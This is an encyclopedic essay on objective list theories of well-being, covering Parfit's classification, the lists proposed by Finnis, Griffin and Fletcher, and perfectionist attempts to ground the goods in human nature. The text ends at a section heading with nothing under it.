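# Objective list theories of well-being

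## What an objective list theory claims and how Parfit defined it

An objective list theory is a theory of well-being, which in philosophy means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. According to such a theory, certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Hedonists believe instead that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad, while desire-fulfilment theorists believe that a thing is good for a person because it fulfils that person's desires. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) named the theory in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, a ten-page appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. Most later writers on well-being, including critics of his approach, have started from his division of theories into these three kinds.

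All these theories are answers to the question of what is good for a person in itself, not what causes people to do well or badly. As Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, house fires generally leave people worse off and access to clean water generally leaves them better off, but only through the further events they cause. A basic good makes a life better in itself and not only through what it brings about. In *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, Clark compares this distinction to one in medicine, where "what is health?" is a different question from "is smoking bad for your health?"

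Well-being also differs from moral goodness. A donation to charity may be morally good and may benefit the people who receive the money, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry notes that whether it is good for the donor is an open question. Being a good person might itself benefit someone, and Parfit puts moral goodness on his sample list, but this claim needs an argument. An account of well-being also doesn't settle what anyone should do about it. Clark observes that this requires knowing what other values are at stake and how right action relates to good outcomes. Philosophers use "welfare", "prudential value" and "self-interest" for much the same idea as well-being.

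The idea that several different things are good in themselves is much older than the term "objective list theory". Aristotle held it and tied it to an account of human nature, while the Epicureans recognised only pleasure and the Stoics only virtue. In the early twentieth century the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore also defended a plurality of goods, including personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty, but he did not think of them as good *for* anyone. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he argued that "good for me" makes no sense as a separate notion. If I say that pleasure is good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure I get is good, or that my getting it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that Moore assumed what he needed to prove, that "good" is the only notion we need to make value judgements. Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021, so the question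 is still open, but a theory of well-being has to treat "good for" as meaningful because it is a theory of what is good for someone.

For a long time the main debate about well-being was between hedonists and their opponents. Desire-fulfilment theories became prominent only in the later nineteenth century. Much of their present standing comes from welfare economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to the preferences that people reveal in their choices. The legal philosopher John Finnis published a list of basic goods in 1980, and in 1984 Derek Parfit gave the name "objective list theories" to views of this kind and classed them alongside hedonism and desire-fulfilment theories.

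### Parfit's three kinds of theory

Parfit divides theories of well-being into three kinds. On a hedonistic theory, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On a desire-fulfilment theory, it is the life that would best fulfil the person's desires over its whole course. On an objective list theory, certain things are good or bad for people, whatever they want. Parfit says the good things "might include" knowledge, rational activity, moral goodness, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent to them, and awareness of true beauty. The bad things might include betrayal, slander, manipulation, deception, the loss of liberty or dignity, sadistic pleasure, and aesthetic pleasure in something ugly. He does not defend the entries one by one.

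Parfit's definition mentions only independence from wanting. Later writers usually add that there must be more than one basic good. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, calls the theory both objective and pluralistic, and means by "pluralistic" that it identifies no underlying feature that the goods share. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, describes a limited pluralism, with several kinds of good but not indefinitely many, whereas on a desire-fulfilment theory virtually anything can be a good if somebody wants it. Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, gives the most careful wording, which requires a plurality of basic goods, at least one of which is not essentially tied to the person's favourable attitudes. Because only one good has to meet this condition, a list theorist can also include the fulfilment of desires, or success in reaching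 one's goals, on the list.

### The stranger, the drug and the blades of grass

Parfit spends most of the appendix on desire-fulfilment theories, which he amends as counterexamples come up. In one counterexample, someone meets a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, feels sympathy, and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The two never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without the sympathiser hearing of it. If the fulfilment of any desire benefits the person who has it, this recovery made the sympathiser's life go better. Parfit finds that implausible, so he limits the theory to desires about one's own life and calls the result the Success Theory. Heathwood objects that a fan's desire for the team to win is not about the fan's life, yet a victory does seem to be a good thing in that life.

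The drug case concerns how to add up desires. What Parfit calls a summative theory gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, in proportion to its strength, and the total measures how well a life goes. Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug and guarantees you a lifetime's supply. You wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you can satisfy at once. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. You would rather not be an addict, but that wish is much weaker than the morning craving. Suppose, using invented figures, that each craving has a strength of 10 and the wish to be free of the drug a strength of 4. Even if the unfulfilled wish counts again each day, your total rises by 6 a day for the rest of your life, so the theory implies that the person who made you an addict has greatly benefited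 you.

Parfit rejects this conclusion and proposes to count only "global" desires, those about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. This includes the preference not to be an addict but excludes the morning cravings. Heathwood doubts that the example is possible. By Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience that someone wants while having it is pleasant, so the injections must be pleasant. If they are also harmless, the addict looks much like a person who loves morning coffee and never runs out of it.

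In both cases Parfit repairs the desire-fulfilment theory rather than turning to a list. Such repairs do not solve the problem raised by an example he borrows from John Rawls. A man knows he could make great progress in some especially useful part of applied mathematics, but he prefers to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. His preference is about the whole of his own life, and he has all the facts. On the Success Theory, then, the grass-counting could be better for him than the mathematics. Parfit adds a nastier example of someone who would most prefer a life of causing other people as much pain as possible without being detected.

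Anyone who thinks these lives are not the best ones for the people who want them needs a standard other than those people's preferences. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already seen this need. He first considered defining a person's good as what that person would want if he accurately foresaw all the consequences, and then settled on what the person would want if his desires were "in harmony with reason". Parfit suggests that the things we have good reason to want might be the same things that an objective list theorist puts on the list.

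A defender of the Success Theory could answer that nobody is like the grass-counter, and that actual people with full information would always prefer something we could accept as good for them. Parfit does not think this is an adequate defence, because anyone who agrees that the preference would be mistaken in the imagined case has given up the claim that preferences determine what is good. A tougher answer is to accept that counting grass is the best life for him if he is fully informed and not suffering from a neurosis. Some people do believe this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the disagreement as fundamental. The case therefore gives a reason to look for another kind of theory only to readers who judge that the grass-counter's preference is mistaken.

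### Which way the explanation runs

On the global version of the Success Theory, what is best for a person is what he would prefer if he knew all the relevant facts. A list theorist might say that the most relevant facts are about what is good and bad for people, and that anyone who knew them would want the good things and want to avoid the bad. If everyone's informed preferences did match the list, a list theorist and a Success Theorist would agree about how good every life is for the person living it.

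Parfit argues that they would still hold different theories, as the case of deception shows. The Success Theorist says that deception is bad for a person because that person does not want it, while the list theorist says that people do not want to be deceived because deception is bad for them. (A hedonist who looks only at the quality of experience has to say that a deception does no harm if the victim never discovers it and it changes nothing in the victim's state of mind.) The Success Theorist would also reject the list theorist's account of why they agree. On the Success Theory, the facts that inform a preference must not be facts about value. They can include what a career would involve or what a friend has been hiding, but not that the career would be good for you. In general, Parfit says, desire-based accounts are purely descriptive, whereas an objective list theorist appeals directly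 to facts about value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sides with the list theorist on whether value or desire comes first, quoting Aristotle's remark that "desire is consequent on opinion". People want to write a great novel because they think it would be a good thing to do; they do not think it good because it would satisfy their desire. This is a fair description of how wanting usually seems from the inside, but it is weaker as an argument about what makes the novel good for its author. A desire-fulfilment theorist can accept the description and say that the opinion behind the desire is false.

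The order of explanation may also differ between items on the list. People who have taken certain drugs report that their sensations have not changed in quality but that they no longer dislike them, and we would regard such drugs as effective painkillers. This leads Parfit to lean the other way on pain, since it suggests that the badness of a pain consists in the person's disliking it. A list theorist can accept this, provided that the value of something else on the list, such as knowledge or freedom from deception, does not depend on attitudes in the same way.

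Parfit asks which of the three kinds of theory we should accept but declines to answer. He ends by sketching a composite view that combines objective worth with desire.

### Listing goods and explaining them

A list of goods does not by itself show that its author holds an objective list theory, because a desire-fulfilment theorist could also list friendship, knowledge and achievement as things people happen to want. To tell the two theories apart, philosophers commonly use a distinction that Roger Crisp drew in *Reasons and the Good* (2006). An enumerative theory says which things are good for people, and an explanatory theory says why those things are good for them. The answers can vary independently. For example, someone might agree with hedonists that pleasure is the only basic good but hold, unlike them, that it is good because it fulfils human nature.

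Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, uses the distinction between enumerative and explanatory theories to re-sort Parfit's three kinds. Hedonism and objective list theories are enumerative because their proponents tell us which things are good. Desire-fulfilment theory is explanatory because its proponents state the condition under which a thing is good for someone. They could also produce a list by saying that all and only the things that fulfil a person's desires are good for that person, but Fletcher calls this a "spare wheel" because it adds nothing to their explanation. He compares the Ten Commandments with divine-command theory, the view that acts are wrong because God forbids them. The Commandments list wrong acts, but nobody would understand divine-command theory better by treating it as another list. Fletcher also keeps the two tasks apart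 because a person may have a view about which things are good and believe that there is nothing informative to say about why.

If Fletcher is right, the usual threefold division sorts some theories by what they list and others by what they explain. Woodard (2012) makes the same complaint in *Classifying theories of welfare*. He also objects that the division leaves out positions that deserve discussion, such as L. W. Sumner's view that well-being is authentic happiness, or the nihilist view that nothing is good for anyone. Woodard would replace the division with two independent classifications. For enumerative theories, he asks whether only experiences can be basic goods, and whether only satisfied desires can be. The answers give four groups, listed here with typical members.

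| | Only satisfied desires count | Other things can count |
|---|---|---|
| **Only experiences count** | Hedonism, if desire is what makes an experience a pleasure | Hedonism, if pleasure is a matter of how an experience feels |
| **Things outside experience can count** | Standard desire-fulfilment theories | Theories with goods such as friendship or knowledge on the list |

The explanatory theories also fall into four groups. Subjective theorists explain why things are good for a person entirely by that person's attitudes. Objective theorists appeal to objective values, perhaps together with attitudes. Naturalists appeal to neither, and might cite facts about biological function. The remaining group holds that no true, general and informative explanation exists. Four lists and four explanations make sixteen combinations, though Woodard does not suppose all are attractive. An objective list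 theory in Parfit's sense belongs in the bottom right of the table and can be combined with any of the explanations except the subjective one. Parfit's goods are good for a person whatever he or she wants, which could not be true of something that was good only because of that person's attitudes.

Clark is harsher about Parfit's division and calls the objective list category an "everything else bin". He objects partly to the word "objective", which can mean that a person's well-being is not up to that person, that it is not a mental state, that others can know about it, or that others may properly interfere with it. Parfit's definition commits a list theorist only to the claim that some things are good or bad for people whatever they want, and leaves open whether others can know about a person's well-being or may interfere with it.

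Eden Lin objects to the re-sorting itself, arguing in "Enumeration and Explanation in Theories of Welfare" (2017) that hedonism, the desire-fulfilment theory and the objective list theory are all both enumerative and explanatory. Prinzing, in *Explanatory perfectionism*, accepts the argument and gives the example of a good journal publishing someone's paper, which is good for the author. Hedonists explain that it is good because it pleases the author, desire-fulfilment theorists because the author wanted it, and many list theorists because it is an achievement. Each of them identifies a property that makes things good for people and uses it to explain why the publication was good for the author.

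Lin's account has the advantage of comparing the theories at the same level. Fletcher asks the list theorist why achievement in general is good, but lets the desire-fulfilment theorist stop at the fact that the author wanted the paper to appear. On Lin's account, we can recognise objective list theorists by asking them why a particular thing was good for someone. Their answer can stop at "it was an achievement" or "it was a friendship", without adding that the person wanted it. They may be unable to explain why achievements are good for people at all, but a hedonist may also be unable to explain why pleasure is.

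## How Finnis, Griffin and Fletcher drew up their lists

A list theorist who counts achievement as good for people needs some grounds for putting it on the list. Parfit offered none for his sample entries. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, Finnis (2011) asks which things we can see the point of pursuing for their own sake. James Griffin asked what people would want if they properly understood what they wanted. Fletcher compares imagined lives that differ in a single good.

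### Goods that need no further reason

Finnis's book first appeared in 1980, and for the second edition he left the text almost unchanged and added a long postscript of corrections. He begins with knowledge that people want out of curiosity, not for a fee or an examination. You wonder how a clock works, or what happened on the night of a murder, and you think it would be good to find out. On reflection you notice that this thought does not depend on the particular subject. For Finnis, you have grasped a basic good when you see that being well informed is better than being muddled, on any number of subjects and for anyone.

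For Finnis, calling knowledge a basic good means that "she wanted to know" can completely explain the point of what someone did. It does not mean that all truths are equally worth knowing, and Finnis gives the weight of the printer's ink in a copy of his book as an example of one that is less so. Nor does it mean that knowledge matters more than other goods or that anyone has a moral duty to pursue it.

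Finnis calls the goodness of knowledge self-evident. He means that people who have some experience of asking questions and getting answers can judge knowledge to be good without inferring it from anything else. The judgement requires that experience, so he does not mean that we are born knowing that knowledge is good. Nor does he mean that everyone accepts it or feels certain of it. He compares the judgement to rules of sound enquiry, such as the rule that we should prefer simple theories that predict successfully. We cannot prove these rules, because any proof would rely on rules of this kind, but it would be unreasonable to reject them.

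Knowledge is the only good on his list for which Finnis adds an argument against sceptics. Someone who sings "I am not singing" refutes the words by singing them. Similarly, someone who seriously argues that truth is not worth having treats the truth of that claim as worth having. A sceptic could reply that the claim is worth stating only because it saves people wasted effort, which would make its truth valuable as a means. Finnis says the argument only defeats objections and does not show that knowledge is good.

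He then looks for other goods of the same standing, and keeps three sorts of thing off the list:

- Urges. Having an urge is a fact about someone's psychology, not a reason to satisfy it. People have urges to be cruel or to take more than their share, and no basic good corresponds to these.
- Material conditions. Nobody can know anything without a working brain, but only the knowledge belongs on the list.
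- Means, including very general ones such as language, law and property. Finnis puts John Rawls's "primary goods" here (liberty, opportunity, wealth and self-respect), because Rawls picked them out as things people need for carrying out almost any plan of life.

The seven goods on Finnis's final list are knowledge, life, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and "religion". Life includes health and, at least provisionally, having children. Play is any performance that people enjoy for its own sake, and aesthetic experience is the appreciation of beauty in nature or in something one has made. Sociability ranges from minimal peace between people to full friendship. Practical reasonableness means using one's intelligence effectively to choose what to do and what sort of person to be. Finnis puts "religion" in quotation marks because he uses the word more broadly than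 for worship, to mean a concern with whether the universe and human freedom have some further source and, if they do, with living in harmony with it. He thinks it is important to have considered reasonably whether there is such a source, even if the answer is no.

Finnis also cites surveys of anthropological research, which found that all human societies value human life, teach their young about more than practical matters, and have friendship, play and some form of religion. He uses these findings to remind readers of possibilities that their own lives may not have shown them. Anthropologists would notice play, for instance, which some moralists might overlook. He does not offer the findings as proof, since everyone might desire something that is not worth having.

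Because Finnis does not rely on agreement, disagreement does not refute him. He asks the reader whether such-and-such is "a good, in itself, don't you think?" He can answer objections, but he has no deeper premise with which to persuade someone who simply says no.

Finnis leaves courage, generosity, moderation and gentleness off his list because he regards them as ways of pursuing the basic goods. Courage, for instance, fits a person to save a life or defend a truth. He makes a similar argument about everything else people pursue. Concern for reputation, for example, combines concerns for truth, harmony with others and real achievement of one's own. He therefore believes his seven goods cover all the basic purposes of human action, although he sees "no magic in the number seven" and invites readers to adjust the details.

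He also holds that no item ranks above another. Each of the seven can seem the most important when we concentrate on it. To someone who is drowning, life seems to matter more than anything, and games and scholarship seem optional. When we think about play, it can seem that we work only so that we can have leisure. A scholar who puts knowledge before friendship may have good reasons, but they concern the scholar's own temperament, abilities and opportunities, not the relative worth of the two goods.

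This argument is not conclusive, because a toothache can also seem like the most important thing in the world to someone attending to it. In the postscript Finnis weakens the claim to say that there is no *single* objective ranking. Life comes first as a precondition of the other goods, while practical reasonableness comes first because it directs how we pursue them.

The postscript also gives a revised list, again of seven items, from a 1997 essay. Aesthetic appreciation becomes a kind of knowledge, and play becomes skilful performance, in work or play, for its own sake. Marriage, which Finnis defines as the committed union of a man and a woman, is new. In 1980 he had treated its elements as parts of life, friendship and knowledge, which he now thinks was a mistake. He acknowledges that others doubt the addition. If marriage is a self-evident good, it may seem odd that he missed it in 1980,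 but he said then that people may misstate a self-evident principle when they try to formulate it. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also means that the self-evidence of the goods doesn't guarantee that any particular version of the list is correct.

### What informed people would want

Griffin arrived at his list in *Well-Being* (1986) through a theory of desire. Skelton (2011), in *Griffin, James Patrick (1933- )*, summarises the theory as the view that a life goes well to the extent that it fulfils the person's informed desires. To have informed desires, a person must make no logical errors, have the relevant information, and appreciate the nature of the thing desired. The strength of a desire depends on its place in an ordering that reflects this appreciation, so an addict's craving might count for little even if it feels intense.

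Griffin thought that people with informed desires would want accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations and what he called "the components of human existence". These components are autonomy, liberty and the basic capabilities that enable someone to act.

Griffin did not regard his theory as an objective list theory. He thought such theories insensitive to individual differences because, as he understood them, they imply that the best life contains the greatest sum of objective values whatever the person's capacities or tastes. Parfit's definition does not imply this. On Griffin's theory, the right balance of goods varies from person to person. Autonomy, for example, is valuable to everyone, but it might make a particular person so anxious that he would be better off without it. The blog post *Griffin* (2006) transcribes a passage in which Griffin adds that people differ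 less in their basic values than in their capacity to realise them.

Griffin's list is the same for everyone, however. He wrote that accomplishment is valuable for everyone and that anyone who fails to recognise this "lacks understanding". Skelton finds it arbitrary to let individual differences affect the balance of goods but not what is on the list, and concludes that Griffin's theory may be as insensitive as the theories he rejected.

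Whether Griffin's theory is an objective list theory depends on why accomplishment is good for someone who does not care about it. Griffin could say that this person would want accomplishment if they understood it, and that its value depends on this hypothetical desire. But if people who understand accomplishment want it because they see that it is valuable, then desire is only a way of finding out what belongs on the list. Griffin seems to favour this second answer in his chapter *Against the taste model*, where the "taste model" is the view that things are valuable because we desire them.

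Griffin moved closer to a list theory in *Happiness* (1998), his entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He returned to the man who counts blades of grass, who may know all the facts, reason correctly and still want to count, so an informed desire has to involve a proper appreciation of its object. Griffin argues that once we require this, it matters much less that the desire occurs and much more what its object is like. He then describes a "list-account", on which well-being consists in having good things such as happiness, accomplishment, deep personal relations and knowledge of basic metaphysical and moral matters.

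One advantage of the list-account is that it limits which fulfilled desires can benefit us. I may want people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, but their flourishing will not make my life better, because it does not come under any heading on the list. Griffin sympathises with the list-account but does not clearly adopt it, since he introduces much of this with phrases like "we might say".

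### Adding and removing a good

Fletcher lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, each of which partly consists in favourable attitudes. He proposes two tests for finding mistakes in a list. The first, for missing goods, is to imagine two people with the same listed goods and then give one of them a candidate good as well. If that person now seems better off, this is evidence that the candidate belongs on the list. The second, for goods that should not be listed, is to imagine two people whose lives differ only in how much of the good they have. If they seem equally well off, this is evidence for removing it.

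We can use knowledge, which is not on Fletcher's list, as the candidate for addition. Suppose two women have the same friendships, achievements, pleasures and so on, but one understands why the seasons change, while the other believes all her life that the earth is closer to the sun in summer. If the first woman seems better off, we have some reason to add knowledge. For the removal test, we could start with Finnis's list, which includes knowledge, and imagine two identical women, one of whom then loses her understanding of the seasons. If she seems no worse off, we have some reason to remove knowledge from the list.

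Fletcher thinks that adding knowledge to his list would count the same benefit twice. When knowledge seems good for someone, he suggests, the real benefit is achieving an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue, and achievement and virtue are already on the list. We may also be thinking of what the knowledge is useful for.

To check this, suppose the first woman heard about the seasons on a radio programme she had not chosen, made no effort to understand it, and never used the information. Fletcher's reply implies that she is no better off than the other woman, whereas according to Finnis she is at least slightly better off. This truth is fairly minor, and a more important one might make a better test, but important truths are hard to separate from the other goods. For example, a man who does not know that his best friend despises him lacks a friendship as well as knowledge.

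The charge of counting twice could also be made against Fletcher's list. Perhaps a scientist's achievement is good for her partly because she now knows something, in which case knowledge belongs on the list and Fletcher has counted part of its value under achievement. The tests can show that two goods overlap, but not which one to keep. Fletcher himself says the evidence they provide is defeasible. He did not have space to test autonomy, aesthetic appreciation, love or freedom, so their absence from his list does not mean they failed.

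### The lists side by side

The table puts similar items in the same row, although few of them match exactly. Griffin's accomplishment, for instance, need not involve any play.

| Finnis, 1980 | Finnis, revised | Griffin, 1986 | Fletcher, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Bodily life: health, vigour and safety | Basic capabilities | – |
| Knowledge | Knowledge, including aesthetic appreciation | Understanding | – |
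| Aesthetic experience | Part of knowledge | – | – |
| Play | Skilful performance in work and play | Accomplishment | Achievement |
| Sociability (friendship) | Friendship | Deep personal relations | Friendship |
| – | Marriage | – | – |
| Practical reasonableness | Practical reasonableness | Autonomy and liberty | – |
| "Religion" | Harmony with the ultimate source of reality | – | – |
| – | – | Enjoyment | Pleasure; happiness |
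| – | – | – | Self-respect |
| – | – | – | Virtue |

Friendship is the only good that all three authors list in much the same form. Some of their differences are about how to classify a good rather than whether it is worth having. Fletcher lists virtue as a good in itself, while Finnis treats particular virtues as ways of pursuing other goods. Finnis leaves liberty off his list because he regards it as a means, but practical reasonableness, which he does list, requires some effective freedom and so covers part of what Griffin lists separately.

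They disagree more deeply about pleasure. Finnis asks whether you would plug yourself for life into Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which could give you any experiences you chose while you floated in a tank. He thinks a sensible person would refuse, because we want to write a great novel or have a friend, not just to have the experience of doing so. Pleasure, he says, is one aspect of fully enjoying such goods, but a friendship that brings no emotional satisfaction is still good to some extent. If he is right about the machine, pleasure is not the only thing that matters to us. But it could still be one good among several, and Griffin and Fletcher need only that to include it on their lists.

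### Bad things and ways of combining goods

Fletcher describes his six goods as only half of an objective list theory, because they leave out what makes a life go badly. Parfit's sample list includes bad things, such as betrayal and deception. Bad things are not always just the absence of a good. A person with no friends may never have been betrayed, and someone in a dreamless sleep feels neither pleasure nor pain. Finnis similarly denies that pain is just a low level of pleasure, in the way that cold is a low level of heat.

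More surprisingly, he denies that pain is in itself an evil of the kind that corresponds to his goods. He argues that people born unable to feel pain die early, so pain is a benefit, at least as a means of staying alive. But this shows only that pain is useful, and something useful can still be bad in itself.

A list also does not settle how the goods on it combine. Fletcher leaves open whether they all contribute equally, and whether a life needs some of them to count as good at all, however much it has of the others. The answer can change which of two lives goes better. Suppose we score achievement, pleasure and friendship from 0 to 10, and Ada's life scores 9, 9 and 1, while Ben's scores 5 for each. If we add up the scores, Ada's life goes better, with 19 to Ben's 15. But if a good life needs at least 3 for every good, and any life below this minimum ranks lower than any life that meets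 it, Ben's life goes better.

Both rules have awkward implications. If we add the scores, enough success can make up for having no friends. If we set a minimum, raising friendship from 2.9 to 3 can matter more than a huge improvement in everything else. Multiplying the scores avoids a sharp cut-off and still favours Ben, by 125 to 81, but a score of zero for any one good would then make the rest worthless. Griffin thought that the best life could not consist of only one or two goods, however much of them it contained. This counts against addition if the scores have no upper limit, but we cannot infer from it which other rule to use.

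Finnis would reject the scores themselves. He compares adding up different goods to adding the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book. We could invent a scale that relates the three, but we would be choosing the weights rather than discovering them. In the postscript he extends the point to different instances of the same good. A holiday at the beach and one in the mountains each have some appeal the other lacks, so even a score for a single good would be arbitrary.

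Finnis is mainly objecting to the utilitarian idea that we should choose whatever produces the most good overall, but his objection also applies to comparing Ada's life with Ben's. He would also reject the required minimum, since he thinks scholars with little capacity for friendship can reasonably devote themselves to knowledge, provided they do not deny that friendship is good.

Finnis does allow some comparisons. A treatment that heals a patient and relieves pain is better than one that only relieves pain, because it offers everything the other does and more. By the same reasoning, Ben's life would have gone better if he had had one more friend and lost nothing else. But Ada has more achievement and pleasure than Ben and less friendship, so we cannot use this kind of comparison to decide whose life went better.

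## Whether the list is arbitrary and whether human nature explains it

Finnis lists "religion" but not pleasure, while Fletcher lists pleasure but not religion. Disagreements like these prompt the objection that any objective list is arbitrary. The objection combines the complaint that nothing explains why the listed things are good for people with the complaint that no principle determines which things belong on the list. Reichlin cites Ben Bradley (2009) for the second complaint.

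An answer to one complaint may not answer the other, just as litmus paper can show which liquids are acids without explaining what makes them acids.

### Goods with nothing in common

One response is that the goods on the list have no common explanation. Andrew Moore wrote that "each good is its own good-maker". On this view, friendship is good for you because it is friendship, and knowledge because it is knowledge. Rice adds that the demand for a shared feature "begs the question against pluralistic theories", since pluralists deny that there is one. This is a fair reply to a critic who assumes that all goods must have something in common. But a critic who doesn't assume this could still ask of each good separately why it is good for anyone, starting with friendship.

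Fletcher answers that hedonists and desire-fulfilment theorists leave something unexplained too, since "all explanation stops somewhere".

The critic could reply that hedonists leave only one claim unexplained, whereas Fletcher, who lists six goods, leaves six. Fletcher agrees that a deeper explanation is better if other things are equal, but they may not be. A moral code that forbids only lying is simpler than one that also forbids murder, but its simplicity gives us no reason to think that murder is permissible.

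A longer list gives its author more chances to be wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that you are 90 per cent confident in each of six goods, one of which is pleasure, and that your doubts about them are independent. You should then be only about 53 per cent confident that all six belong on the list. But hedonists also take a position on all six, because they deny that the other five are good in themselves. On the same figures, the chance that pleasure is good and the other five are not is less than one in 100,000. A hedonist would say that the doubts are not independent, since a single argument might undermine the other five goods together. For example, if we value friendship and knowledge only because they usually please us, neither belongs on the list. Whether hedonism is the better theory therefore depends much more on whether such an argument succeeds than on the number of unexplained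 claims.

Fletcher's reply is less helpful for deciding what belongs on the list. A hedonist would say that play is not a basic good, because it is not the same thing as pleasure. A list theorist has no such rule and must consider play on its merits, perhaps by comparing imagined lives with and without it.

### Deriving the goods from human nature

Perfectionists believe that what is good for human beings is developing or exercising capacities central to human nature. This would explain why items belong on the list and provide a rule for deciding which ones do.

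The best-known argument of this kind is Aristotle's "function argument". Aristotle held that the good of any being lies in performing its characteristic activity well. He thought the characteristic activity of human beings is reasoning, so our good lies in reasoning well, which he took to mean in accordance with the virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being objects that this appears to confuse being a good human being with having a life that is good for you. Someone could agree that a good human being is virtuous and still think they would benefit more from pleasure or power. The entry adds that Aristotle's portraits of virtuous and vicious lives give his conclusion some support independent of the function argument.

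The most extensive modern version of perfectionism is Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993). Von Kriegstein's *Perfection and Success* sets out the structure that perfectionist theories share. They start from the principle that developing and exercising central human capacities is good, then specify which capacities are central and what developing and exercising them involves. To avoid arguing in a circle, perfectionists must identify the central capacities without first deciding which ones are good to use.

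1. **He defines human nature.** It might consist of the properties that only humans have, but Fletcher, in *Perfectionist Theories of Well-Being*, points out that there may be no capacity unique to humans, in which case there would be no human nature. Hurka looks instead for essential properties, those that nothing could lack and still be human. Some of these are trivial, such as taking up space, which we have in common with rocks. He therefore counts only the essential properties that humans have as living things.
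2. **He identifies the capacities.** They are our physical capacities, theoretical rationality (forming beliefs) and practical rationality (forming intentions and acting on them).
3. **He works out the perfections.** Exercising theoretical rationality to a high degree means having many true and justified beliefs that are related in complex ways, and this amounts to knowledge. Practical rationality leads in a similar way to achievement, and our physical capacities lead to a body that works well.

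According to von Kriegstein, Hurka treats knowledge as the most valuable of several plausible interpretations of theoretical rationality, so the third step involves a judgement about value. Hurka drops Aristotle's claim that people perfect themselves only by acting morally.

Hurka does not offer this as a theory of well-being. He thinks that knowledge and achievement are simply good, and that everyone has reason to promote them in anyone's life. In *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'* (2021), he compares two arguments that we should promote only pleasure. The first has the premise that only pleasure is simply good. The second has the premises that only what is good for individuals is simply good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. Since both reach the same conclusion, Hurka asks what "good for" has added. Von Kriegstein still treats the 1993 theory as one about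 well-being, because Hurka is plainly interested in the same questions as writers on well-being. Later perfectionists such as Gwen Bradford use the term "well-being" themselves.

A perfectionist and a list theorist can accept the same list. Both can say that a scientist's discovery was good for her because it gave her knowledge, but the perfectionist will add that knowledge is good for her because it develops her capacity to reason. In his encyclopedia article *Perfectionism* (2021), Hurka similarly distinguishes perfectionists in a broad sense, who just list objective goods, from those in a narrower sense, who ground the goods in human nature.

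The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) places Finnis among philosophers who list goods without appealing to human nature, but Reichlin groups him with those who do. Finnis accepts that different things would be good for us if our nature were different, but he denies that we discover the goods by studying human nature, because no conclusion about what is worth pursuing follows from facts alone. He thinks we learn what human nature is partly by understanding what is worth doing.

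His point about facts does not refute Hurka, who starts from a principle about value as well as facts. His point about the order of discovery is more damaging. If we need to know which activities are worthwhile before we can describe human nature, we cannot use that description to decide what goes on the list.

### Unwanted capacities, pleasure and pain

Critics of perfectionism often point to human capacities that seem worthless or bad. Von Kriegstein asks what we should say if it turned out that discriminating against outsiders was a central human capacity. He suspects that most people would give up the perfectionist principle rather than accept that such discrimination was good in itself.

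*Problems for Perfectionism* (Bradford 2016) defends perfectionism against objections of this kind. Bradford argues that an example like this may refute one account of human nature without refuting perfectionism in general, although it would be a bad sign if every account failed. She also considers the capacity to suffer hypothermia, and expects a good account to leave it out because hypothermia usually kills people and so conflicts with their other capacities. But she adds that such a conflict is to be expected in an account of a good life, and this comes close to using a view about what is good to decide what human nature contains.

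Pleasure is another difficulty for the appeal to human nature. Daniel Haybron imagines Angela, a diplomat who could either retire in comfort or take on a demanding assignment. The assignment would exercise more of her abilities, but she might well be better off retiring. Antti Kauppinen replies that past exercise of our capacities counts too, and that a well-rounded life exercises each capacity at some point, including those for friendship and feeling that Angela would use in retirement. Bradford worries that a well-rounded life would then also have to exercise our capacities for pain and sadness.

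Hurka's own solution was to count pleasure as a separate good that perfectionism does not explain. In his later book, *The Best Things in Life*, he holds that the best things are pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Bradford objects that counting pleasure separately gives up perfectionism's main advantage over an objective list, which is that it explains all the goods in the same way.

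Perfectionists have even more trouble explaining why pain is bad. In *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, Fletcher begins with the simple idea that pleasure is good for us because feeling it exercises our senses. But a toothache exercises them as much as a massage does, so by this reasoning it should be good for us too. Richard Kraut suggested that our senses are disordered when we are in pain. This is true of phantom pain in a lost leg, but not of pain in a broken leg, when the nerves are working properly. Yet the two pains are equally bad in themselves if they feel the same and last equally long.

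Bradford's later account appeals to practical reason instead of the senses. Almost everyone has the general aim of feeling good. When we are in pain, we fail to achieve this aim, so our practical reason is operating but producing the wrong result. She calls this "malfillment". The account explains why toothache is bad and treats both leg pains alike.

Fletcher objects that pain is also bad for newborn babies, who cannot yet adopt aims. A perfectionist could reply that babies may want the pain to stop, but an unfulfilled desire need not be a failure of any capacity. Fletcher wants Tottenham Hotspur to win the league every season, and when they don't, this does not show that his capacity to desire is defective. Perfectionism might instead be true only of adults, while pain is bad for babies because of how it feels, but it would be strange if the feeling stopped making pain bad for them as they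 grew up.

A perfectionist could deny that pain is bad for babies and say that we evolved to believe it is because this belief leads us to protect them. Fletcher is not persuaded, but he admits that he cannot argue against this without assuming what he is trying to prove. Even so, most people will be more certain that pain is bad for babies than of any theory of human nature.

### Knowledge, achievement and luck

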